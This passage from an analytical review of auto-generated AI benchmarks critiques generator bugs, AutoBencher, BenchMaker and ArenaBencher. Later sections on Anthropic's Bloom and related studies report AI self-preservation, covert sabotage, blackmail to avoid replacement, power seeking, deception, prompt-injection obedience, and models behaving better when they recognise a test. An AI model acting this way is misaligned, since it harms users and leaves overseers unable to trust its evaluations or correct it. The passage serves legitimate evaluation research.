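A single run of reinforcement learning on Reasoning Gym lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU score to 43.2%, while training the model on Reasoning Core left it with 62.5%. Sileo and colleagues suspect that the Reasoning Gym run was unstable and do not treat the comparison as reliable.

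### Programs that compute the wrong answer

People often assume that generated problems have correct answers because a program calculates them. Sileo and colleagues tested this assumption by having language models review the code of the generators and solve easy sample problems. When a model's answer did not get full credit, a stronger model and then a person examined the case. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators:

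- A Reasoning Gym task asks whether a simulation will come to a halt. Its scoring program converts the text "False" into a truth value, which Python treats as true because the text is not empty. Any answer at all gets full credit.
- Another Reasoning Gym task labels some invalid arguments as valid. It could accept "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs".
- A third sometimes reverses family relationships, so that a daughter-in-law becomes a mother-in-law.
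- In SynLogic's version of Futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs, the program chooses the signs at random without looking at its stored solution. With the usual four signs, only (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the solutions obey all of them.

These counts do not show that Reasoning Core is the more accurate collection, because Sileo and colleagues had repeatedly corrected their own generators during development and knew which collection they were auditing.

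A solver like BeyondBench's would catch the Futoshiki error because it checks solutions against the stated rules, but it would miss an error in a puzzle's written description because it works on the program's internal version of the puzzle. Srivastava and colleagues' claim of "zero false positives or negatives" is therefore stronger than their method can support.

ICLR Blogposts accepts that generators make some errors and proposes to correct the score for them. Suppose a share ε of the problems is faulty and the model passes a share q of those. Its observed score is then a weighted average, which gives:

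true score = (observed score − ε × q) ÷ (1 − ε)

If 10% of the problems are faulty and the model passes 30% of those (q = 0.3), an observed score of 75% corresponds to a true score of (0.75 − 0.03) ÷ 0.9 = 80%. Evaluators would have to measure q separately for each model, and again after any training on the generator. A model trained on the reversed family relationships may learn to reproduce the mistake. It would then score higher on fresh problems from the same generator and lower on any correct test of the same subject, which is an extreme form of generator overfitting.

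### Two explanations for transfer

When training on a generator's problems raises a model's scores on other tests, the model may have learned a general ability, or the other tests may resemble those problems in structure, wording or type of answer.

The gain on DROP is hard to interpret. Answers in both Reasoning Core and DROP are usually short, so the model may partly have learned to answer briefly. However, Sileo and colleagues found that the model did not become worse at predicting long answers. Procedural Warmup also has short answers but lowered the DROP score, which is further evidence that brevity alone does not explain the gain. Reasoning Core also includes word problems and questions about tables, which require some of the same counting and comparing as DROP. The gain may therefore reflect an improvement in those skills, but not necessarily in reading comprehension, which DROP is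 also used to measure.

The BBH result is weaker evidence of a general ability, because the final test used the part of BBH most like the training problems. Sileo and colleagues kept the algorithmic tasks for that test and used the non-algorithmic ones during development because those resembled the generators less. This was a sensible precaution against choosing generators that merely imitate the development tasks.

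Training can also help on one kind of reasoning problem and hurt on another. On BeyondBench, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B did 9.2 points better than the general version on number sequences but 20.8 points worse on the hardest puzzles. Formatting probably explains part of that loss, since only 78% of the mathematics version's answers to the puzzles followed the requested format, compared with almost all of the general version's.

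A control could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the reasoning. Researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary DyVal problems and another on problems with the same descriptions that ask only for the value of a leaf, which the text states outright. If both copies improved equally on GSM8K, the reasoning in DyVal's problems would have contributed nothing. If only the first improved, researchers could then try tests that look less and less like trees of arithmetic operations. Rozen and colleagues' experiment with numbers suggests that those tests should differ from the training problems in several ways.

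## AutoBencher and other benchmarks written by language models

Procedural generators only work for subjects in which a program can compute the answer. A language model can write questions about anything, including history and economics, but its answers may be wrong, and its questions tend to be ones that other models can also answer. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) is designed to solve both problems. It is also meant to choose the topic of the test, so that it can find subjects on which good models do unexpectedly badly.

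### Choosing a topic by optimisation

A topic in AutoBencher is a short description such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", for which a language model can write a set of questions. Li and colleagues rate each topic on four properties:

- Salience is 1 if the topic is important and 0 if it is not. In factual subjects, they count a topic as important if its Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views.
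- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean.
- Novelty is high if existing tests are a poor guide to how the models rank on the new one.

If v is the list of the models' accuracies on the new questions, the last three are:

difficulty = 1 − max(v)

separability = average of |v − mean(v)|

novelty = 1 − rank correlation of v̂ and v

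Here v̂ is the list of accuracies that a linear regression predicts from the models' scores on existing tests. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50%. Difficulty is 0.30 and separability is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.067. If the regression had predicted the top two in the opposite order, the rank correlation would be 0.5, so novelty would also be 0.5. The program looks for the salient topic with the highest value of

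novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

which is 0.5 + 0.30 + 0.67 = 1.47 in this example. The factor of 10 puts the three terms on a similar scale.

### From a topic to a set of questions

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo proposed the topics and wrote the questions. A search in history goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics, and the program drops those with too few page views.
2. For each remaining topic, the program retrieves Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 Turbo uses them to write 50 questions with answers.
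3. A weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mistral 7B, answers the questions without seeing the articles.
4. GPT-4 Turbo receives the list of topics with the weaker model's accuracy on each, for example 90% on important events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science. It then proposes five more topics that should be harder.

After eight rounds, about 20 topics are left. All 17 models under evaluation answer each topic's questions, and the program picks the topic with the best total. GPT-4 Turbo then writes several hundred questions about it. The search costs about $15.

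The articles give GPT-4 Turbo information that the tested models must recall. When it wrote economics questions without them, the best models answered everything correctly and the median score was 95%. With the articles, the best score was about 68%. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo writes each question with a Python program and uses the program's output as the answer, while the tested models must work without Python. For other languages, it writes the question in English and then translates it, which fails for languages that the translation system translates badly.

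A question can be flawed even when its source is good. One published item on the Permian extinction reads "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?" Two published items on "probability of two dependent events" have correct answers, but the events in them are independent, such as rolling a die and then flipping a coin.

### Harder and less predictable tests

Li and colleagues compared AutoBencher's questions with the corresponding parts of MMLU, the general knowledge test. They also gave crowd workers the topics AutoBencher had found and asked them to write roughly 50 questions on each, with access to Wikipedia.

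| Subject and topic | Novelty, MMLU | Novelty, AutoBencher | Novelty, crowd workers | Difficulty, MMLU | Difficulty, AutoBencher | Difficulty, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History (secret societies) | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.103 | 0.440 | 0.269 |
| Economics (Fordism) | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.056 | 0.321 | 0.130 |
| Science (Permian extinction) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.268 |

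Li and colleagues describe AutoBencher's datasets as 22% more difficult and report that existing tests predict the ranking of models on them 27% less well. Both figures are percentage-point averages over the three subjects in the table. Li and colleagues also claim improvements in every domain, but in their results AutoBencher scored lower on difficulty in the multilingual test (0.113 against 0.606) and on separability in mathematics (0.122 against 0.178).

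The claim about separability is doubtful in the other subjects too. Li and colleagues report a gain of about one point. But the accuracies they published for all 17 models are on average 6 to 9 points from the mean on AutoBencher's questions, compared with 13 to 15 points on MMLU. By their own formula, MMLU separates these models better. The reported gain may refer to a smaller group of strong models.

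The crowd workers' questions helped check whether AutoBencher had found gaps in models' knowledge or just quirks in how particular models respond to GPT-4 Turbo's questions. On all three topics, the crowd workers' questions also produced a less predictable ranking than MMLU, which supports the view that the topics themselves are unusual. But these questions were easier than GPT-4 Turbo's, and in science they were easier than MMLU's.

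The weaknesses of individual models were less consistent. This table gives each model's rank among the 17 in history, economics and science, in that order.

| Model | MMLU | Questions by GPT-4 Turbo | Questions by crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7, 7, 6 | 3, 7, 6 | 7, 8, 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 5, 2 |
| Gemini Pro | 6, 6, 7 | 16, 15, 14 | 8, 15, 5 |

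Gemini Pro's poor results were the paper's most striking finding, and the abstract lists Fordism and the Permian extinction as gaps in the model's knowledge. Gemini Pro also did badly on the crowd workers' questions about Fordism, but it ranked fifth on their questions about the Permian extinction, two places higher than on MMLU. The gap in its knowledge of the Permian extinction therefore seems to depend on GPT-4 Turbo's questions.

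Small samples make these ranks even less certain. Every published economics score for AutoBencher is a rounded multiple of 1/42, which suggests that the models answered only 42 questions. If so, GPT-3.5 Turbo (seventh place, 60%) got just five more questions right than Gemini Pro (fifteenth place, 48%).

Li and colleagues warn that AutoBencher can produce strange or insignificant results and that users should check the questions by hand. They say it should "complement, not replace" benchmarks made by people. Its search is useful for suggesting topics, which someone can then test with questions from another source.

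### Documents, descriptions and old tests as starting points

Later systems differ mainly in what they start from. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a user's own documents. It converts them to plain text, splits them into passages and summarizes each document. Several language models then write questions about each passage, with the summary for context, and must quote the words that support each answer. The program discards questions whose quotations do not closely match the passage, and merges questions that mean nearly the same thing.

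The program protects against invented quotations, but it does not check whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. To test YourBench on material that models could not have memorised, Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025.

BenchMaker needs only a description of the task and the format of the questions. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, first measured what goes wrong when someone simply asks a language model for a benchmark. The questions were repetitive, many answers were wrong, and the model's difficulty ratings were almost unrelated to how often other models failed. BenchMaker has a remedy for each problem:

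- For variety, it assigns random attributes to each question, writes five versions and keeps the one that differs most from earlier examples.
- To reduce wrong answers, it checks each step while writing. It then solves the finished question several times, and if the most common solution disagrees with the stored answer, it compares the two lines of reasoning.
- To measure difficulty, it uses its own error rate on the question instead of asking itself for a rating.
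- To raise difficulty, it shows itself the hardest questions so far and asks for a harder one.

The table shows the effect when GPT-4o mini writes the benchmark. Label correctness is scored by an automatic judge and scaled so that the human-made benchmark gets 1. The last column is the correlation between 21 models' scores on the generated benchmark and their scores on the human-made one.

| Task and method | Label correctness | Accuracy of difficulty ratings (rank correlation) | Correlation with human-made test |
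|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, plain prompt | 0.692 | 0.115 | 0.654 |
| Mathematics, BenchMaker | 0.922 | 0.450 | 0.931 |
| Language understanding, plain prompt | 0.882 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Language understanding, BenchMaker | 1.032 | 0.461 | 0.969 |
| Common sense, plain prompt | 0.878 | 0.062 | 0.844 |
| Common sense, BenchMaker | 0.987 | 0.445 | 0.946 |

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the items of an existing benchmark. GPT-4o describes the skill that an item tests and writes five new versions, then checks whether each has a correct answer and still tests that skill. Three models, drawn at random from a pool of six, try the valid versions. The program uses the hardest versions as examples for the next round, and after three rounds it keeps the hardest. Liu and colleagues averaged over several models in the hope of avoiding items that only one of them fails,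 a problem that also arose with DASH.

On GSM8K, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 74.1% to 26.4%. But the same six models were used both to guide the selection of questions and to measure these drops, so the results do not show whether the new questions are unusually hard for other models. The drops are also poor evidence of memorisation, since the program was designed to choose harder questions.

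*ArenaBencher* claims in its abstract that its updates are fair and also separate the models better, but separability fell on all three benchmarks. The paper defines fairness as how evenly errors are spread across the models, and separability as how far apart the models' accuracies are. The two always add up to 100, so one can improve only if the other gets worse. On GSM8K, fairness rose from 84.8 to 87.8 and separability fell from 15.2 to 12.2.

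Every six months, ArxivRoll builds a new private test from recent articles on the preprint server arXiv, with tasks such as putting passages in order, filling gaps and predicting what comes next. It uses each test for one round of evaluation. It also estimates how much of a model's score on public benchmarks comes from contamination or from training that favours some kinds of task over others. That estimate is harder to interpret than the score on the new test, because a model that has never seen any test questions may still be better at school mathematics than at ordering passages of a scientific article.

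### What it means when two benchmarks agree

Developers of such systems often defend them by showing that the new test ranks models in the same order as a trusted one. Shashidhar and colleagues used Wikipedia pages to make new versions of seven MMLU subjects for less than $2 each. They report that the new questions were harder but ranked the models in exactly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00. Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists, while Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line.

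The perfect correlation comes from seven averaged points. Shashidhar and colleagues describe these as average model scores, but they tested eight models on seven subjects, so each point may represent a subject instead of a model. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the Spearman correlation was 0.30. This lower figure is more relevant to YourBench's intended users, who want to know which model is best on their own documents rather than on an average of seven subjects.

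BenchMaker's correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is based on more models, 21 in all. They range from Phi-2 and Vicuna-7B, small models from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, a very large one. As with HaloQuest, this wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Even the benchmark produced by the plain prompt had a correlation of 0.867, despite its repetitive questions and wrong answers.

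A simple calculation shows how much the range of models matters. Suppose each model's score on the new test equals its score on the old one plus an unrelated deviation. Then

Pearson correlation = s ÷ √(s² + d²)

where s is the standard deviation of the old scores and d that of the deviations. If the models differ widely, with s = 20 points and d = 5, the correlation is 20 ÷ √425 = 0.97. If someone compares only the leading models, with s = 2 and the same deviations, it falls to 2 ÷ √29 = 0.37. A correlation of 0.97 can therefore come from a test that is nearly useless for choosing between two good models.

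High agreement with an older test is still some evidence for a new one. If BenchMaker's questions had been nonsense or had measured an unrelated skill, its scores would not have followed MMLU-Pro's so closely. But the agreement also counts against one of the main reasons for making a new test, which is contamination of the old one. If leaked questions had raised some models' MMLU-Pro scores much more than others', a clean test should have ranked the models differently. The correlation of 0.969 suggests that this did not happen on a large scale among these 21 models. Contamination could still have raised every score by a similar amount, since adding ten points to every score leaves both kinds of correlation unchanged.

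Li and colleagues consider it a defect when a benchmark ranks models much as earlier ones do. They conclude that MMLU lacks novelty because its ranking correlates 94% with those of earlier tests such as ARC. Their own search rewards disagreement with earlier rankings, which can come from a real gap in a model's knowledge, contamination of the older tests, or bad questions. For example, Mistral 7B moved from fifth to third of six models on ArenaBencher's version of GSM8K. Leaks may have distorted the original ranking, or the rewritten questions may have been harder for the models that Mistral overtook.

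A benchmark's correlation with an existing one, whether high or low, is not enough to validate it. An evaluator who wants to replace MMLU could test how well the new benchmark agrees with it separately among models of similar strength. The evaluator could also check any large change in rank with questions written by people, as Li and colleagues did with Fordism.

### Wrong answers

People have checked samples from four of these systems, with different criteria:

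| System | Sample | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | Mathematics, economics, history and science | 3% to 7%, depending on the subject |
| YourBench | 2,000 questions | about 15% |
| BenchMaker | 80 questions | 7.5% |
| ArenaBencher | 100 rewritten GSM8K problems | 4% |

Doctoral students checked AutoBencher's mathematics answers, and crowd workers compared its other answers with Wikipedia. Li and colleagues put the overall error rate at 5%, at the upper end of the 1% to 5% they cite for human-made datasets. YourBench's figure is higher partly because annotators also rejected questions that were unclear or did not make sense. The figure varied with the model that wrote the questions. 96% of o3-mini's questions were valid, but they had little variety. Of BenchMaker's six faulty items, three had wrong answers and three had confusing questions. An automatic judge found only three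 of the six, so its scores can miss many errors.

Wrong answers in a test's answer key can make the test look harder than it is. When Yuan and colleagues added the two answer checks to BenchMaker's mathematics questions, the label score rose from 0.660 to 0.987, and the models' average error rate on the hardest questions fell from 54.8% to 43.4%. Evidently, bad labels had caused about a fifth of the apparent difficulty. When they later made the questions harder, the error rate rose to 65.0% and the label score fell to 0.922. ArenaBencher has the same risk because it keeps the question versions that models fail most. One of its faulty rewrites left out a time needed to solve the problem.

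Yuan and colleagues argue that a moderate share of wrong labels does not affect whether one model's lead over another is statistically significant. Their argument assumes that both models agree with the wrong labels equally often. Without that assumption, the observed lead of model A over model B is

observed lead = (1 − K) × true lead + K × (p_A − p_B)

where K is the share of faulty items and p_A and p_B are the rates at which the two models give the wrong reference answer. If the rates are equal, the second term disappears and the faulty items only shrink the lead. With K = 7.5%, a true lead of 5 points becomes 4.6. But suppose A belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the questions and makes the same mistakes, so that p_A is 60% and p_B only 20%. A then gains 0.075 × 40 = 3 points, enough to give it a clear lead over an equally good rival.

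### Does the writer favour its own family?

A benchmark written by a language model could also favour related models, because its questions may cover facts those models have learned or use familiar wording. In AutoBencher, GPT-4 Turbo chose the topics, wrote the questions and graded the answers, and each of these steps could have favoured OpenAI's models.

Li and colleagues see no sign of this bias, because Claude 3 models often scored highest. But Claude 3 might have led by more if another model had written the questions. A better test is to compare each model's rank on GPT-4 Turbo's questions with its rank on the crowd workers' questions. In history, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked third on GPT-4 Turbo's questions and seventh on the crowd workers', which is consistent with a bias toward GPT models. In economics and science, its two ranks differed by only one place. GPT-4 Turbo ranked fourth in economics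 and third in science on its own questions, but first in both subjects on the crowd workers'. There are too few questions for these ranks to establish a consistent bias or rule out a small one.

AutoBencher's search might also hide a bias, because it used the errors of weaker models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to choose topics. This would tend to lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and could offset any advantage it got from the wording.

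Li and colleagues also let Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an economics test, and found the same relative order of the GPT and Claude models. This is evidence against a large bias, although it covers only a few models. To measure a smaller one, an evaluator could have both writers make questions on the same topics and calculate

family effect = (GPT score − Claude score, questions by GPT) − (GPT score − Claude score, questions by Claude)

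Suppose a GPT model scores 60% and a Claude model 62% on questions written by GPT, but 55% and 63% on questions written by Claude. The GPT model trails by 2 points on GPT's questions and by 8 on Claude's, so the family effect is 6 points. YourBench reduces the problem by using question writers from several families, which works only if the tested model's own family does not supply most of them.

### Training with the tool that writes the test

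A language model can always write more questions, but new questions about the same material may test the same facts. Li and colleagues generated three sets of questions on one topic with different random seeds, and models' scores on the sets correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. This shows that the test is reliable, but it also means that a model trained on one set about Fordism would probably do well on the next without being any better at economics.

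The same tools can produce training data. Yuan and colleagues list this among BenchMaker's possible uses, and Shashidhar and colleagues report that a project is already using YourBench to build training sets for systems that search documents before answering. If developers train a model on a tool's questions and then test it with the same tool, part of the gain in its score may be generator overfitting. New source documents, as in ArxivRoll, protect against memorised facts but not against practice at a particular type of question. An independent test would need a different question generator as well as different documents.

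### Items that run but do not test the right thing

Software tests seem to offer an objective check on a generated item, because a program either runs or fails. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) presents a system that turns a researcher's written specification into such tests. For program repair, the specification might ask for real bugs in popular Java projects, each with a test that exposes it.

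A language model first makes the specification precise, for example by defining "popular" as at least 100 stars on GitHub. Software agents search for suitable bugs and write scripts that install the project, run the tests and apply the known fix. BenchMeUp then reruns the scripts in a fresh environment. The test must fail on the buggy program, pass on the fixed one, and fail again when the fix is removed.

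Bouzenia and Pradel requested 50 items for each of four tasks:

| | Items |
|---|---|
| Requested | 200 |
| Built | 198 |
| Packaged successfully | 196 |
| Usable by existing tools from start to finish | 189 |
| Met every validity criterion | 180 |

A valid item had to match its source, the specification and the expected outcome. Most of the 18 items that failed came from the task of reproducing reported software issues. Some did not meet the specification's conditions, and others did not produce the expected result. At least 9 of the 189 usable items must therefore have been invalid, and a tool's score would have included them without any error message.

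The 91% pass rate may be an overestimate. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 items by hand and found that six had defective scripts for checking solutions. Such a script can run without errors and still accept a bad repair or reject a good one. They also gave the same specifications to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which delivered all 200 items, but only 10 met every criterion.

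## Bloom: generated tests of unwanted behaviour

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Bloom, a tool that uses language models both to invent test situations and to judge the results. A program that generates addition problems can also compute the answers, but it can't calculate whether a chatbot has flattered someone or tried to prevent its own shutdown. That requires reading what the chatbot wrote and making a judgement, and two readers may disagree.

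### Statements written by a language model

An earlier project, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), kept the judging simple by asking yes/no questions. For many of its tests, a language model wrote statements that someone with a certain trait would or would not agree with. A second model selected the statements whose intended answer seemed clearest. The tested model then had to say whether it would make each statement itself. Perez and colleagues made 154 datasets with this and similar methods. Crowd workers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

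Those ratings apply to individual items, so they can't show whether a large set of statements covers a trait or keeps repeating one idea. The yes/no format is also a weakness, because a model may deny that it would resist a shutdown and still resist one when it has a task to finish and the tools to interfere. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that existing tests of behaviour are few, take a lot of work to build, and are often tied to one format.

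### From a description to a score

A Bloom user writes a configuration file called a seed, which is not the same as the random seed of a procedural generator. It describes the behaviour, selects the models for each stage and may include example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding:** a language model reads the description and examples, and writes an account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
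2. **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios. Each specifies the situation, the user, the tools and the standing instructions for the tested model.
3. **Rollout:** a model acts out each scenario with the tested model. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. **Judgment:** a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Another model summarises the whole set.

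The main result is the elicitation rate:

elicitation rate = conversations that score 7 or more ÷ all conversations

One of the behaviours is "delusional sycophancy", which means encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. In a typical scenario, a user claims to communicate telepathically with a pet. If 12 out of 100 such conversations score at least 7 for how strongly the tested model plays along, the model's elicitation rate is 12%.

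Anthropic published results for 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 0% for delusional sycophancy and for covert sabotage on instruction, 10% for self-preservation, and 43% for favouring its own work when asked to judge. DeepSeek V3's rates were mostly between 70% and 91%.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, acted out and judged all these tests, and the Claude models had the lowest overall rates of unwanted behaviour. Bias towards Claude models is unlikely to fully explain this, since Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85% for self-preservation.

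### Agreement with human judgement

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Anthropic gives the rank correlations, some of which are:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
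| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

With only 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison favours Claude models, because the developers refined the judge's instructions by looking at the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. Suppose people give five conversations scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge always scores two points higher: 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate (the share of conversations scoring at least 7) rises from 20% to 60%. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores best at the ends of the scale. In a few cases, either the model or the humans gave a low score and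 the other gave a high one. The researchers found no common cause for these disagreements. Some of the conversations were full of technical jargon and others were borderline.

They also had judges score each of 50 conversations five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did, especially on self-preservation. However, consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

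### Models with a known quirk

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters users, so there is no correct rate to check Bloom's against. Gupta and colleagues therefore made models that should show a given behaviour often, by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to adopt one of ten quirks, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. For each quirk, they used Bloom to run 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. The judge could not see the instructions.

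Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The rate of defending objects, for example, was close to 0% in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one, and the rate of giving in to users' mistaken claims rose from about 0% to about 44%. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model had a rate of about 65% and the altered one about 57% when Bloom had example conversations. After reading the conversations, Gupta and colleagues concluded that the ordinary model really did promote itself that often.

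This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a large difference in behaviour, but the test was easier than it may seem, because Bloom invented its scenarios from the same description that was used to instruct the altered model. If that description left out an important form of flattery, the altered model would probably not show it and the scenarios would probably not test for it, so Bloom would still pass. A harder test would use models trained to have a quirk, with one person preparing the model and another writing the description for Bloom.

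### New runs and different settings

Bloom normally generates new scenarios on each run, even with the same seed file. Gupta and colleagues found that elicitation rates usually varied little between repetitions. Some variation is unavoidable, since a rate near 50% from 100 independent conversations has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The error can be much larger if the scenarios resemble each other. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 conversations consists of ten basic scenarios with five versions of each. If all five versions always had the same outcome, the set would carry only as much information as ten conversations, and the standard error near 50% would be 16 points instead of 7. In practice, the versions of a scenario had similar scores when the average score was very high or very low, and much less similar scores when it was in between.

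The choice of models in the pipeline can affect results more than chance does. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios for growing cheerfulness, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 when other models acted them out. The model that writes the scenarios also affects their content, as in AutoBencher. When asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant.

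Rankings can change as well. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work, then varied one setting at a time. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the order never changes. Random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of rankings, which provides a useful comparison:

| Setting | Values tried | Kendall's W | Average for random rankings |
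|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Maximum length of conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning effort of Bloom's models | 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model with almost every setting, so Anthropic's description of the rankings as "largely consistent" is fair for that model. But the order of the other three changed considerably with the reasoning effort, and a W of 0.38 is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.21). Any quoted Bloom score should therefore come with its seed file, as Gupta and colleagues recommend.

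Bloom also ranked these four models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test of self-preference. The agreement is less impressive because the team gave Bloom four example conversations that imitated the earlier test.

### Why Bloom invents new scenarios

Anthropic gives two reasons for replacing tests of behaviour. Old tests may enter the training data of new models, and models may improve so much that a test no longer measures what its developers intended. Gupta and colleagues add that researchers can use better models to regenerate a test with more complex and realistic scenarios.

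New scenarios protect against item overfitting but not generator overfitting. In a separate study, Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in its agentic misalignment test, which checks for behaviour such as blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced. The training reduced bad behaviour on that test but not on automated audits that were not used in the training. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

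### Do improvements carry over to other benchmarks?

A larger experiment tested whether training against several benchmarks at once gives better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small open models. For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test items. The researchers kept one more benchmark secret from the agents.

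They measured progress on a benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

For instance, a rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark score unimproved.

Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its items and 25 model responses. They required that:

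- the reference answers were correct;
- the benchmark differed from the others for that behaviour in its domain, the way its items were made, its scoring or its type of interaction;
- the responses showed the behaviour itself and not a misunderstanding of the task;
- the test took no more than about 30 minutes.

They also required at least 25 scorable samples and an initial score between 0.05 and 0.9, to leave room for improvement.

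A single difference was enough to satisfy the second rule, so some benchmarks were closely related. For example, all three deception benchmarks came from one dataset, MASK. The secret benchmark had to test the same mechanism with material from another domain or with new scenarios. The table shows five of the ten sets.

| Behaviour | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Secret benchmark |
|---|---|---|
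| Deception under pressure | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Answering disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | HarmBench, two parts of JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | Open-Prompt-Injection, two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Seeking power | Two measures from the MACHIAVELLI text games, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
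| Violating privacy | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench |

For all ten behaviours, the method with the best overall score also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. If each comparison had been a coin toss, this would have happened about once in 1,000 experiments. For power seeking and privacy, the secret test was an unseen part of a benchmark that the agents had also worked on, so those two results are weaker evidence. The other eight secret tests came from benchmarks the agents hadn't worked on. A small improvement was enough to count as a win, so the ten wins don't mean that the full gains carried over.

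Training against a single benchmark worked much worse. One team of agents worked only on Open-Prompt-Injection, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. Generator overfitting was therefore 69 percentage points measured against the first of these benchmarks and 83 against the second.

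Chen and colleagues repeated this for jailbreaks, with three teams each working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that team had not worked on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Some methods just made the model refuse more. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

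The researchers also used Petri to test methods from different points in the agents' rankings. In Petri, an Anthropic tool, one model improvises conversations to bring out bad behaviour in another. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
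| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the benchmark ranking. The method ranked first for deception did no better than one ranked near the middle. The best methods may have owed part of their lead to quirks of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a limit to how safely such small models can behave, and note that four methods per behaviour are too few to tell whether progress stopped.

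### When a model recognises a test

Even a good score on entirely new scenarios can mislead if the model recognises that they are tests and behaves better because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a is the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests, then

measured rate = a × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

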